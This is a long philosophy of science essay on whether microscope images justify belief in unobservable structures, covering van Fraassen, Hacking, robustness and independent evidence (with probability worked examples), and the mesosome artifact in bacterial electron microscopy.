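This is probably the best reply available to Hacking's microinjection examples, which van Fraassen had left unanswered, but it has an awkward consequence. The virtual cup looks the same from the left and from the right because software keeps track of its position. This software is a hidden structure that explains why the views agree. An empiricist who uses the comparison must either say that two microscopes can agree about a platelet without a hidden structure to explain it, or take no position on the matter.

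### Rainbows, reflections and microscope images

In 2001 van Fraassen suggested that we think of microscopes as engines that create new phenomena. The more usual idea, that a microscope is a window on a world too small to see, goes back to the seventeenth century, when Henry Power hoped that microscopes would one day show "the Solary Atoms of Light". On van Fraassen's view, a microscope produces new images in the way that an electromagnet under a sheet of paper arranges iron filings into curves nobody had seen before. A good theory has to account for those images, but people do not have to treat them as views of something else.

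He prepares for this with a demonstration by the physicist Arthur Zajonc. A lamp shines into a box so that the beam touches neither the walls nor anything inside. Someone who looks in sees only black until a lever moves an object into the beam and the object lights up, because people see lit objects rather than light itself.

Van Fraassen's main example is the rainbow. A rainbow looks like an arch over the land, but two people in different places see it in different locations, and it shifts against the clouds when either of them walks. If it were a thing, they could agree on where it was. Yet everyone can see one, cameras record it, and it always appears at an angle of 42 degrees, so he calls it a "public hallucination" rather than a private one. He puts mirages and reflections in water in the same group. Paintings and photographs don't belong in it because they are objects in their own right,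 and dreams and after-images don't because nobody else can inspect them.

Some public hallucinations, such as the reflection of a tree in a lake, are pictures of real things, while others, such as rainbows, are not. Van Fraassen called the first kind "copy"-qualified in *Scientific Representation* (2008), but philosophers disagree about where he put microscope images. Feser reads him as grouping them with reflections, and objects that a copy must be a copy of something, which would concede the realist's point. According to Larraín, van Fraassen thought it was not irrational to remain neutral about whether microscope images are copies. Kusch reads him the same way, and notes that van Fraassen put them on the "copy" side of his diagram but in brackets, to mark his agnosticism. Feser's objection does not apply to this neutral position.

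The rainbow shows that an image can be public, law-governed and easy to photograph without being an image of any object. It does not count against the argument from coincidence, though, because rainbows fail the test that the dense bodies pass. If two people photograph a rainbow from different places, it appears in front of different hills, whereas Skaer's dots stayed in the same part of the same square. Van Fraassen accepts that microscope images do not have the rainbow's instability, and that people can consistently think of them as images of real things, but he denies that people have to think of them that way.

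He does point to one difference between a microscope and a lake. Someone standing by the lake can see both the tree and its reflection, and can measure how the tree, the reflection and the viewer's position relate. These measurements justify calling the reflection a picture of the tree. With a microscope, people can see the image but not the structure, so they can only postulate that the two are related in the right way.

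The difference is less sharp than it looks. People can look at a flea or a fine hair with and without a low-power microscope and measure how the image relates to the object. They can then increase the magnification gradually. At some point they can no longer check the image by eye and have to assume that the relation still holds, so van Fraassen is right that they postulate something. But they are extending a relation they have measured, as people do whenever they use a thermometer or a map in a new place. They can also test this assumption, because two microscopes built on different principles would probably begin to disagree if the relation broke down at high magnification.

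### Teller, Alspector-Kelly and the experience of looking

Paul Teller accepted in 2001 that many instruments create new phenomena for us to look at. A spectroscope, for example, spreads light into a spectrum, and the user looks at the spectrum. But he thought that someone who looks at a paramecium, a single-celled organism, through a microscope sees "not an image, but the paramecium itself", as Larraín quotes him. Teller compared talk of microscope images with an old theory, which van Fraassen himself rejects, that people never see tables and chairs, only patches of colour in their own minds.

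Van Fraassen agrees that looking into a microscope does not feel like looking at an image, but he denies that this feeling shows what is happening. If someone connects the microscope to a projector, the paramecium appears on the wall, and most people will then say that they see an image. It would be odd if adding a projector changed what the microscope reveals. He also distinguishes, in every experience, between what happens to a person and the judgement the person immediately makes about it. Someone who trips over a marmot might take it for a cat, and Teller could likewise be mistaken in judging that he sees a real paramecium, however convinced he is.

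He is right about this, but people who watch a football match on a screen also see images, and they still have excellent reason to believe that there are players. So even if microscopists only ever see images, it does not follow that they should withhold belief in paramecia. Feser makes much the same point about spectacles as Maxwell did, and thinks that a microscope is more like spectacles than like a reflection in a lake.

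Marc Alspector-Kelly developed Teller's case in 2004. He argued that ordinary seeing also depends on assumptions about how objects, light and eyes are related. In an Ames room, a distorted room that looks normal through a peephole, a person in one corner looks like a giant and a person in the other like a dwarf. Someone who sees a tree assumes that no such distortion is present. Since this assumption doesn't stop us from saying that we see the tree, he reasoned, similar ones shouldn't stop us from saying that we see a cell. His criterion is whether an instrument reliably connects what we experience with what is there, and whether it gets the features right. We know from optics and electron physics that good microscopes do both.

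Kusch defends van Fraassen on both points. He grants that ordinary seeing has presuppositions, but a child can see a tree without knowing them, whereas we expect an electron microscopist to know a long list of things that can go wrong and to rule them out. On the second point, van Fraassen can accept optics and electron physics without believing their claims about unobservable things. He then takes these theories to describe dependable connections between observable preparations and observable pictures. Alspector-Kelly assumes that they describe a connection with the cell itself, which is what van Fraassen doubts.

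Kusch also thinks that few readers find van Fraassen convincing because people have absorbed a realist theory of microscopes so thoroughly that it shapes their experience of using one. On this view, Teller's feeling that he sees the paramecium reflects the theory and so cannot be evidence for it. Kusch observes that people readily say the Hubble Space Telescope lets them see distant objects, but become less willing to when they learn that a computer added the colours.

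This is a plausible account of Teller's argument, but Kusch also extends it to Hacking's arguments, where it is much less convincing. Skaer compared the positions of dots on two sets of photographs, which van Fraassen himself classifies as ordinary visible objects. He did not have to feel that he was looking into a platelet to do this. Someone who thought microscopes were engines for making pictures could have made the same comparison and been just as surprised by the result.

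Sara Vollmer (2000) argues in *Two Kinds of Observation* that van Fraassen was right to make a distinction but based it on "human chauvinism". She points out that we can observe some things too small for the naked eye by the same physical principle as things we can see unaided, and thinks the line should follow that principle instead. Belief would then not depend on the limits of human eyesight. But where the line falls depends on how we describe the principle. An ordinary light microscope works by the same principle as the eye if the principle is forming an image with light, but arguably does not if, like the textbook writer Gage, we define it by how diffraction builds the image. The proposal also gives little weight to agreement between unlike instruments, which Hacking values because the instruments are unlike.

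### Is belief ever compulsory?

By 2001 van Fraassen was no longer trying to show that realists are unreasonable. He says he respects the rationality of people who believe more than science requires, and that he means his arguments to show that believing less is also rational. Since Hacking had never called his evidence conclusive, both men could be right. The evidence could make belief in dense bodies very reasonable without making it unreasonable to suspend judgement.

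Van Fraassen illustrates this with Siméon Poisson, who believed that light consists of particles. Poisson designed an experiment to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, but the result supported it. Poisson might have said afterwards that, given the earlier evidence, no rational person could have believed anything else. Van Fraassen disagrees. If Poisson had been forced to choose between the two theories, he should clearly have chosen the particle theory, but he was free to remain agnostic. Van Fraassen adds that if evidence could compel belief, reason would sometimes have compelled people to believe falsehoods, which he finds unacceptable.

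This is not obviously unacceptable. Someone who glances at a reliable clock that stopped an hour ago may be entirely reasonable to believe the wrong time, and rather unreasonable to refuse to form any opinion. Poisson's case is more persuasive because the theory of light was a large and open question. Dense bodies seem to lie somewhere between the two, since saying that something in a platelet has a certain arrangement is a much smaller claim than a theory of what light is.

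Van Fraassen's more recent example comes from physics. For about a century, educated people have pictured matter as made of tiny particles, and experiments produced tracks and spots that seemed to confirm this. Later theory implied that the number of particles can be indefinite, and can even differ between observers in relative motion. Van Fraassen says particles are rather like rainbows in that respect. This is a good reason to be cautious about describing unseen things as little objects, but a weaker reason to doubt that the dots in a platelet are where two microscopes show them, since their arrangement does not depend on what matter ultimately is.

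Another difficulty is that the same reasoning permits agnosticism about observable things. If we may remain agnostic about granules because evidence never compels belief, the same could be said of dinosaurs, which nobody has observed either. Alan Musgrave complained that it is "a curious sort of empiricism" that favours a yeti, because someone might one day see it, over an electron for which there is far more evidence. According to Duncan and Lugg, van Fraassen answers that belief should keep pace with what we could possibly experience, because restricting it to what people have actually observed would lead to extreme scepticism. This explains why he allows belief in things nobody has yet observed, but it does less to explain why evidence from microscopes should not support belief in things we cannot see unaided.

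Alspector-Kelly puts this as a dilemma. If van Fraassen appeals to the empiricist principle that we should stick to experience, then we should learn from science how far experience reaches, and Alspector-Kelly thinks science includes microscopes. If van Fraassen says only that his attitude is one of several permissible ones, it is hard to see what is especially empiricist about it. Kusch replies that the two readings of scientific results can't be decided between by science, because both fit everything that people observe. This shows that van Fraassen's position is consistent, which is all he now claims for it, but it gives someone who already believes in dense bodies no reason to stop believing in them.

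Scientists' attitudes do not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that constructive empiricism is an interpretation of science, and its correctness does not depend on what scientists think they are doing. It would be embarrassing for the view if scientists' attitudes were dramatically at odds with it, but the encyclopedia cites a 2020 survey of practising scientists by James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén as evidence that they are not.

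### Would an empiricist want better eyes?

Dellsén has since raised a new problem for van Fraassen. It begins with Gideon Rosen's objection to manifestationalism, the even more cautious view that science aims only at theories that are right about what people actually observe at some time. Rosen imagined an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. She alone may dig in the last unexplored patch of ground, and she could also destroy it. If manifestationalism were correct, she could guarantee success by destroying the site, since no urn could then turn up to contradict her theory. On van Fraassen's view, destroying the site would not guarantee success, because her theory has to be right about every observable urn, including those nobody ever digs up.

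Dellsén argues in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that van Fraassen faces a similar problem, because what counts as observable changes when the community of observers changes. Paul Churchland imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope over one eye, and van Fraassen agreed that if we accepted them as members of our community, what they can observe would become observable for us. Dellsén calls this "epistemic immigration" and uses "epistemic upgrading" for cases in which existing members improve their own powers of observation.

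Suppose a theory of electromagnetism is correct about everything we can observe today, and then beings who can perceive magnetic fields join us. The theory now has to be right about the fields too. If it isn't, it is no longer successful in van Fraassen's sense, although neither the theory nor the fields have changed. Scientists who wanted that kind of success would therefore have some reason to keep the newcomers out. For a realist, the standard is truth, which doesn't depend on what observers can perceive. Dellsén notes that scientists show no sign of worrying that new observers will make their theories fail, and thinks it would be absurd if they did.

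Dellsén considers two replies an empiricist could make. The first is that a change in what is observable changes the aim of science, so comparing success before and after is like comparing success at two different games. Dellsén answers that a chess player who knows the rules are about to change will prepare for the new rules, and would prevent the change if it was going to hurt her. The second is that science also aims to make more things observable. Dellsén thinks the realist can explain why this would be a good aim, since it helps people find out what is true, while the empiricist has to posit it separately. He is not sure that the problem is fatal, and suggests that it might help to count as observable everything that will ever be observable to the community.

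Gava (2024), in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, defends van Fraassen. His main reply is that nobody ever knows that a theory is right about everything observable. Scientists can know at most that it has not failed yet, so it would be bizarre for them to protect a success they cannot recognise. He adds that the same reasoning would be a problem for realists. If a theory might already be true, further experiments might waste money, but nobody concludes that scientists should stop testing.

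This reply weakens Dellsén's argument but doesn't quite refute it. People often protect things they only might have, and requiring a theory to get more things right can never make it more likely to pass. The comparison with realism is also imperfect, because more testing of a true theory may waste money but cannot make the theory false.

Gava's other point is stronger. In Gava's example, a researcher studying how hornets fly puts a hornet's wing under a high-resolution microscope. A realist says that she sees new details of the wing. Van Fraassen says that the microscope and the wing together have produced a new image. But people can see the image, so even on his view it counts against any theory of hornet flight that conflicts with it. He therefore has no reason to fear a better microscope. This reply covers instruments, and it may also cover Churchland's humanoids, if we can treat their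 reports as one more visible or audible result.

It also means that when an image conflicts with what people expected, the constructive empiricist, like the microscopist, has to decide whether to revise the theory of hornets or the theory of the microscope. If the odd detail is an artifact, it gives them no reason to revise the theory of hornets. A second instrument can help them decide, whether or not they believe in anything behind the image, but only if it would not have produced the same artifact.

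## When are two instruments independent, and how much does their agreement add?

Hacking's comparison of microscopes is an argument from robustness, the agreement of several different methods on one result. People use such arguments every day. For example, a table's edges are in the same place whether someone looks at them or feels them, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) gathers examples from perception, physics and biology and describes a common procedure. An investigator uses several independent ways to detect, measure or derive something and looks for what stays the same across them. The investigator then works out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and tries to explain any cases where it fails.

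Wimsatt opens with Charles Peirce's remark that philosophical reasoning should resemble a cable of many fibres, not a chain, and supports it with a simple calculation. If a conclusion depends on m steps in a row, and each has a probability p of being wrong, they are all correct with probability (1 − p)^m. With ten steps and a 5 per cent chance of error at each, that is about 60 per cent. If there are instead m independent ways to reach the conclusion, and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m. Three such methods that each fail one time in five will all fail once in 125 times.

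This is the chance that every method will fail, calculated before anyone has seen a result. A microscopist with two matching pictures wants to know instead how probable the structure is now, which also depends on how probable it was to begin with. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and Wimsatt warns that even the best investigators can miss a lack of independence for a long time.

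### Two meanings of independence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, point out that philosophers have used "independent" in two ways. Two methods are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, physical processes, assumptions or theories. Hacking meant this when he called the processes in his two microscopes "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". People can usually judge ontic independence by comparing the instruments, without considering any particular hypothesis.

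Conditional independence concerns the results. Two methods have it if, once it is given whether the hypothesis is true or false, the result of one tells us nothing further about the result of the other. Let H be the hypothesis that a structure is present, let E1 and E2 be positive results from two instruments, and let Pr(E1 | H) be the probability of E1 if H is true. Conditional independence then requires that

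Pr(E1 and E2 | H) = Pr(E1 | H) × Pr(E2 | H)

Pr(E1 and E2 | not H) = Pr(E1 | not H) × Pr(E2 | not H)

Stegenga and Menon's full definition adds that each result must raise the probability of H by itself.

Conditionally independent results often agree. A newspaper and a radio station usually report the same score for a baseball game, because both reports depend on what happened in the game. The reports are conditionally independent if, given the actual score, a mistake in the newspaper does not make a mistake on the radio more likely.

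The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

Pr(E1 and E2 | H) / Pr(E1 and E2 | not H) = [Pr(E1 | H) / Pr(E1 | not H)] × [Pr(E2 | H) / Pr(E2 | not H)]

If the two results are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each ratio is greater than 1, the product is greater than either, so the two results together support H more strongly than either does alone.

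Suppose the prior probability that a structure is real, before anyone looks, is 0.1. Each instrument detects a real structure with probability 0.9 and reports one that isn't there with probability 0.1, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. We update by multiplying the odds by this ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9, and one positive result makes them even, a probability of 0.5. A second, conditionally independent positive result makes them 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9.

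In the same calculation with 1,000 samples, 100 contain the structure and 900 do not. Both instruments give a positive result for 81 of the 100 and for 9 of the 900. Of the 90 samples with two positive results, 81 contain the structure.

Wimsatt's formula puts the chance that both instruments wrongly report a structure at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. Yet after two positive results the chance that the structure is absent is 1 in 10, because most samples didn't contain it. If the prior probability had been 1 in 1,000, two positive results would have raised it only to about 7.5 per cent. Stegenga and Menon make a related point about realism. Conditional independence guarantees that agreement raises the probability of a hypothesis, but it doesn't show that we should believe the hypothesis.

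### A fault that both instruments share

Now suppose the two instruments share a fault. When the structure is absent, something in the preparation makes both show it with probability 0.08. Each instrument's total false positive rate is still 0.1, so someone who tested them one at a time would notice no difference.

Of the 900 samples without the structure, the shared fault now produces two false positives in 72, and the instruments' separate errors coincide in less than one more. Two positive results therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of 81, and the probability of the structure rises only to about 0.53. The second instrument has added almost nothing to the 0.5 that the first one gave. The effect of a shared fault depends on how common it is:

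| Probability of the shared fault when the structure is absent | Likelihood ratio of two positive results | Probability that the structure is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | about 45 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | about 15 | 0.63 |
| 0.08 | about 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | about 8 | 0.47 |

Even a fault that occurs once in a hundred samples nearly halves the likelihood ratio. In the last row, where the instruments share all their false positives, two positive results are slightly weaker evidence than one. This is because the second instrument always repeats the first one's false positives but detects a real structure only nine times out of ten.

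Adding more instruments does not solve the problem if they all have the same fault. If the shared fault has a probability of 0.08, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.08, or 12.5, even if every instrument detects real structures perfectly. Agreement among a hundred instruments would leave the probability that the structure is real at about 0.58.

A shared bottleneck is a doubtful step or assumption on which several apparently different methods depend. Pseudorobustness, a term that Stegenga and Menon trace to Wimsatt, is agreement that looks independent but is not. The conclusion the methods agree on may be false, as with the mesosome, a supposed part of bacterial cells, or true, as with the early evidence that genes are made of DNA.

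Something that two methods share weakens the evidence from their agreement only if it has a real chance of being wrong. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods rest on entirely separate theories, but think this does little harm when the shared theory is as well established as wave optics.

Wimsatt's own example involves mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve such models, some by people sympathetic to the idea and others by sceptics. Nearly all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection was often strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

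Wade then went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker than it was. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One assumption allowed groups to differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction have a far greater effect on selection. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, which could lead modellers to the same assumptions without their copying one another. Nobody would have found this habit by counting the ways the models differed.

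### Two clues that count against each other

Avoiding shared bottlenecks is not always enough. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder case in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla, California. The murderer left behind a blond hair and some type A blood. The laboratory tests for hair and blood share no doubtful assumptions, so the two clues are ontically independent.

Suppose there are 100 suspects. Of the 50 from La Jolla, 30 are blond and 30 have type A blood, but only 10 have both traits. Of the 50 from elsewhere, 20 are blond and 20 have type A blood, and these are the same 20 people.

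Of the 50 blond suspects, 30 come from La Jolla, so the hair alone raises the probability of a La Jolla murderer from 50 to 60 per cent. The blood alone has the same effect. But only 10 of the 30 suspects who are both blond and type A come from La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability to about 33 per cent. If the clues had been conditionally independent, they would have raised it to about 69 per cent.

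Both tests worked perfectly, but the clues together count against La Jolla because the two traits seldom occur together there and always occur together elsewhere. Something similar could happen with microscopes. Suppose a real body in a cell could take up a fluorescent stain only after losing the material that makes it electron-dense, while clumps of fixative were both electron-dense and fluorescent. Each microscope's picture alone could then be evidence for a real body, but a match between them would suggest a clump.

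In a second example, a nurse reports that a hospital patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports that the patient is receiving another. Each drug alone improves the chance of survival, but together they form a lethal toxin. Stegenga and Menon consider the objection that the two reports are not independent because the drugs interact. They reply that this changes what ontic independence means. People could no longer judge it from the instruments alone, and would have to consider how each result bears on the hypothesis, as they already do for conditional independence.

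Stegenga and Menon admit that both cases are contrived and do not claim that they are common. In microscopy, a shared fault is probably the bigger worry. Still, the La Jolla case shows that using "unrelated chunks of physics" does not by itself guarantee that agreement between two instruments adds anything.

### Which explanation does the new method rule out?

Investigators also don't need conditional independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water moved constantly. He suspected that the pollen's unusual shape was responsible, so he tried pollen from other plants, which moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. Physicists later explained it by the movement of molecules in the liquid, and Jean Perrin cited its persistence through all these changes as evidence for this explanation.

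Schupbach observes in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that experiments with two kinds of pollen are not conditionally independent. Suppose the molecular explanation is false and a vital force in living matter moves the grains. Seeing one kind of pollen move would then make us expect another kind to move too. Testing other pollens was still useful, because it ruled out the shape of the original grains as the cause.

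Schupbach proposes that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods left open. We should expect the same result from the new method if the favoured hypothesis is true, and a different result if the rival is true. Switching to powdered stone meets this condition when the rival explanation is a vital force, even though almost everything else about the experiment stays the same.

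He makes this precise with a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a result e:

[Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | not e)] / [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | not e)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when h makes e almost certain. A new method separates two hypotheses if the favoured one scores close to 1 for the method giving the same result again, and the rival scores close to 1 for the method not giving it. When the two hypotheses exclude each other, eliminating the rival supports the favoured one by an amount that depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results, so ruling out a far-fetched rival adds very little.

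For the two instruments with a shared fault, the probability after one positive result is 50 per cent that the structure is real, 40 per cent that the shared fault produced the result, and 10 per cent that the instrument made an error of its own. A second positive result, from a different microscope examining the same slices, nearly rules out the instrument's own error but not the shared fault, so the probability that the structure is real rises only to 53 per cent.

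Suppose the shared fault comes from the fixative, and the investigator keeps the original microscope but looks at unfixed material. If the pattern is still there, the 40 per cent drops out of the calculation. Assuming a real structure would certainly show up again, the probability that the structure is real rises to about 0.83, even if the microscope is certain to repeat its own error. Changing the preparation is much more useful here than changing the physics of the instrument.

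There is a rule of probability that covers all of these cases, whether or not the results are independent. Once E1 is known, E2 multiplies the odds by

Pr(E2 | H and E1) / Pr(E2 | not H and E1)

This factor is 9 for the conditionally independent instruments and about 1.1 with the shared fault of 0.08. It is one third for the blood in La Jolla, once the detective knows about the hair. Following Schupbach's advice means choosing a method that makes the denominator small. Conditional independence is one way to do that, and Stegenga and Menon claim only that it is sufficient.

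This approach works best when people can list the plausible rival explanations. A method chosen to rule out a vital force may not catch an error nobody has thought of. A very different instrument may avoid such an error by luck, which is a good reason to value ontic independence even though it doesn't guarantee that the error will be avoided.

The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Caterina Marchionni gave a similar account in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (2016). Triangulation means using several independent sources of evidence about one phenomenon. Kuorikoski and Marchionni treat it as causal reasoning about whether the phenomenon or an error in the procedure produced the data. Another source is valuable because it helps control for the likely errors of the others. Their example is the debate in economics over whether people care about what others receive. People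 who give money away in a laboratory game may do so because an experimenter is watching, so evidence from outside the laboratory is useful even if it has other faults.

On this account, investigators infer only that a phenomenon exists, as Skaer did, and not a theory of what it is.

Harris adds in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) that the thing measured never fully explains a reading. A bathroom scale shows a certain weight because the person weighs that much and because the scale works. Likewise, dots in a platelet explain the dots in a picture only if the microscope works. Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but thinks it fails for many groups of models. If twelve models imply that group selection is weak, its weakness in nature cannot by itself explain why they do, since their results follow from what the modellers assumed.

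### Does agreement deserve special credit?

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, thinks that philosophers have greatly overrated agreement between methods. He objects, among other things, that conditional independence is too easy to get. Suppose an experiment indicates that a claim is true, and a scientist repeats it the next day. If the claim is true, Hudson argues, the second result depends only on how reliably the experiment detects the truth, so the two results are conditionally independent. Anyone could then make a claim as probable as the evidence can make it by repeating one mediocre experiment with trivial changes. Since science doesn't work like this, he concludes that conditional independence cannot explain why different methods are valuable.

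This argument uses only half of the definition, which also requires the results to be independent if the claim is false. Repeated experiments often fail that condition. For example, a fixative that produced a clump on Monday will probably produce another on Tuesday. Hudson suggests that his problem arises because repeated procedures share causes unrelated to the truth of the claim, but those shared causes prevent the repetitions from being conditionally independent.

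Repetition helps when errors are random. Wimsatt describes how engineers combined many pictures of Mars so that the random noise averaged out. The processing also removed Deimos, one of the planet's moons, because it was in a different place in each picture. Processing more pictures in the same way would have removed it again. The engineers restored it only because they knew it was there and could adjust the program.

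Formal work on varied evidence also suggests that the kind of error matters. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann questioned whether varied evidence is always better, using a model in which an unreliable source gives random answers. A run of positive answers from one source then suggests that the source is reliable, which can make up for the lack of variety. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, found that variety regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased. But when the model allowed degrees of independence, more independence still did not always mean stronger support.

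Hudson also objects that independent methods can agree on something false. He responds to an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which several witnesses report the same licence number for a cab. With six letters or digits there are about 2.2 billion possible numbers, so two witnesses who were guessing would almost never agree. Hudson then imagines that the driver can change the plate, so that ten honest witnesses with good eyesight all report the same number even though it is not the cab's real one.

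The witnesses correctly report the number on the plate, even though it isn't the cab's real number. Their agreement makes it nearly certain that they did not make the number up, but it doesn't show how the number got onto the plate. Skaer's comparison had a similar limit, since both microscopes were used on the same prepared slices. Agreement supports a conclusion about the last thing the methods had in common, and investigators can be misled if they assume that this was the undisturbed specimen.

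In the worked example, two instruments that are both wrong agree whenever both show a structure. They are far less likely to agree by chance when both have to show the same detailed pattern, such as a licence number or Skaer's dots. But a fault they share can make both show the same detailed pattern, just as a real structure would.

Hudson recommends using reliable methods to find different properties of a thing and checking whether they fit together, instead of collecting many proofs of one claim. For example, something that tastes sweet, has a whitish interior and is crunchy is probably an apple. The phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, which Galileo saw through his telescope, were hard to reconcile with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, even though people in the sixteenth century could have found several separate reasons for that belief.

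This is good advice, and biologists did something similar when they studied what dense granules contain and what happens in patients who lack them. But it is closer to an argument from robustness than Hudson suggests. Stegenga and Menon's ideal case is a hypothesis with two different consequences and separate evidence for each. Hudson's approach also needs independence, because a single clot of stain could be round, electron-dense and fluorescent, and those properties would fit together without being evidence about the living cell.

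Hudson is right that reliability matters more than the number of methods. An instrument that detects 99 per cent of real structures and gives false positives 1 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 99, which is higher than the 81 from two ordinary instruments that agree. But an investigator has to know that the instrument's error rate is that low, and one common way to find out is to compare the instrument with another method.

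### What an investigator must know

Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can often know that their methods are conditionally independent. Experimenters would need to know how often both instruments give a positive result when the structure is absent, and they cannot work that out from the instruments' designs.

Researchers can begin by tracing the steps from the specimen to each result and noting which ones the methods share. In Skaer's comparison, the shared steps included fixing and slicing the platelets. For each shared step, researchers need to know how likely it is to go wrong and whether an error there could produce the pattern in both pictures. They also have to include their own choices. If they adjusted one instrument until it matched the other, as van Fraassen suspected, that adjustment would count as a shared step.

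The most direct test is to use both instruments on samples known to lack the structure and count how often they are wrong together. In 1,000 such samples, each instrument in the worked example gives about 100 false positives, with or without the shared fault. Both will be wrong about the same sample roughly 10 times if their errors are independent, and roughly 80 times with the shared fault of 0.08. The instruments' separate error rates therefore can't show whether they are independent.

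Samples known to lack a structure can be hard to find, because someone needs another way to know it is absent. Patients whose platelets lack dense granules provide such samples, but for a newly reported structure there may be no specimen that everyone agrees lacks it. The investigator can then change the preparation step that the instruments share, for example by freezing the cells instead of fixing them with chemicals, and see whether the pattern still appears.

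The investigator must also say which question the instruments are supposed to be independent about. If technicians set the scales of two microscopes with the same faulty ruler, the microscopes could still be independent about whether a body is present, but not about its size.

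## What happened when instruments agreed, and when they disagreed?

The mesosome was supposed to be a folded bag of membrane that was part of the bacterial cell, and the evidence for it once looked stronger than Skaer's evidence for the dense bodies. It appeared in bacteria prepared in several ways, under both light and electron microscopes. Electron microscopists took their pictures as evidence for it for about fifteen years, but later concluded that their preparations had produced it.

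### A structure that appeared with the fixative

To see inside a bacterium with an electron microscope in the 1950s, a microscopist had to fix the cell with chemicals, embed it in a hard material and cut it into very thin slices. In 1958 Antoinette Ryter and her colleagues published a procedure that used osmium tetroxide as the fixative and gave reproducible pictures. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls what microscopists found. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James saw a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome. Chapman and Hillier had already reported "peripheral bodies" in 1953. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the electron microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam, called these structures "chondrioids" because she took them for the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in more complex cells.

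The evidence for mesosomes was varied. As Stegenga and Menon recount, Fitz-James used several fixation techniques and both kinds of microscope, and also reported mesosomes in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species and tried to find out what they did. Ryter followed them through series of slices and proposed that a mesosome ties the cell's DNA to the cell membrane, then divides in two and draws the copies of the DNA apart. Hacking had said that agreement between microscopy and biochemistry convinces people more than optics does, and mesosome researchers had some evidence from each. But a biochemist who breaks open bacteria will collect pieces of membrane whether or not those pieces formed a separate structure in the living cell.

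Around 1967 Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began to study *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracture. In this technique, the microscopist freezes living cells without fixing them chemically, breaks them open in a vacuum and deposits metal on the broken surface to make a replica for the electron microscope. Frozen yeast could grow again after thawing, which was a good reason to think that freezing did little damage. Nanninga found no mesosomes in bacteria prepared this way, but mesosomes appeared when he treated the bacteria with osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

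The second result is as important as the first, because it showed that freeze-fracture could reveal mesosomes in fixed cells. If Nanninga had looked only at untreated cells, someone could have said that the technique was unable to show them. Someone could still have argued that mesosomes were real but fragile, and that freezing destroyed them unless osmium had hardened them first. So the comparison made the fixative the most likely source of the mesosomes but didn't quite settle the matter. Nanninga had changed the preparation and used an electron microscope for both sets of pictures. Looking at fixed cells with another kind of microscope would probably have shown mesosomes again.

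Conference audiences reacted to his results with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. In 1971 he softened his published conclusion to a remark that "some care is needed" with chemically fixed material. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague's memoir of the same laboratory, van Iterson took fixed cells of another species as confirmation that DNA is attached to the membrane, while Nanninga remained sceptical. Microbiologists did not withdraw the discovery until the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Hudson's *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003).

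Stegenga and Menon trace the mistake to a shared technique for preparing the samples. This does not obviously explain the mesosomes that Fitz-James reported in living cells. Different injuries may make bacterial membranes fold up in much the same way. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* describes *Bacillus subtilis* grown for twelve hours with diaphorin, which inhibits its growth. Mesosome-like membranes filled some of the treated cells but were not conspicuous in the untreated ones. Antibiotics often have a similar effect. If a stain can do this too, two preparations with no chemical in common could produce the same artifact because the membrane reacts the same way to both, and checking only whether the chemicals differed would not reveal this.

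Some bacteria do seem to have folded inner membranes. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) rapidly froze two strains of that species without chemical fixation and found folds in about 35 per cent of the cells, mostly near the tips. They consider the folds real partly because the same shapes appeared in separate cultures of both strains. That makes a one-off accident unlikely, but they suspended and froze every culture in the same way, so the preparation could still have produced the folds. Other laboratories have found similar folds in other species, which is better support. These findings don't show that the mesosome of *Bacillus subtilis* is real, because that species belongs to a different group of bacteria.

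### Did robustness fail?

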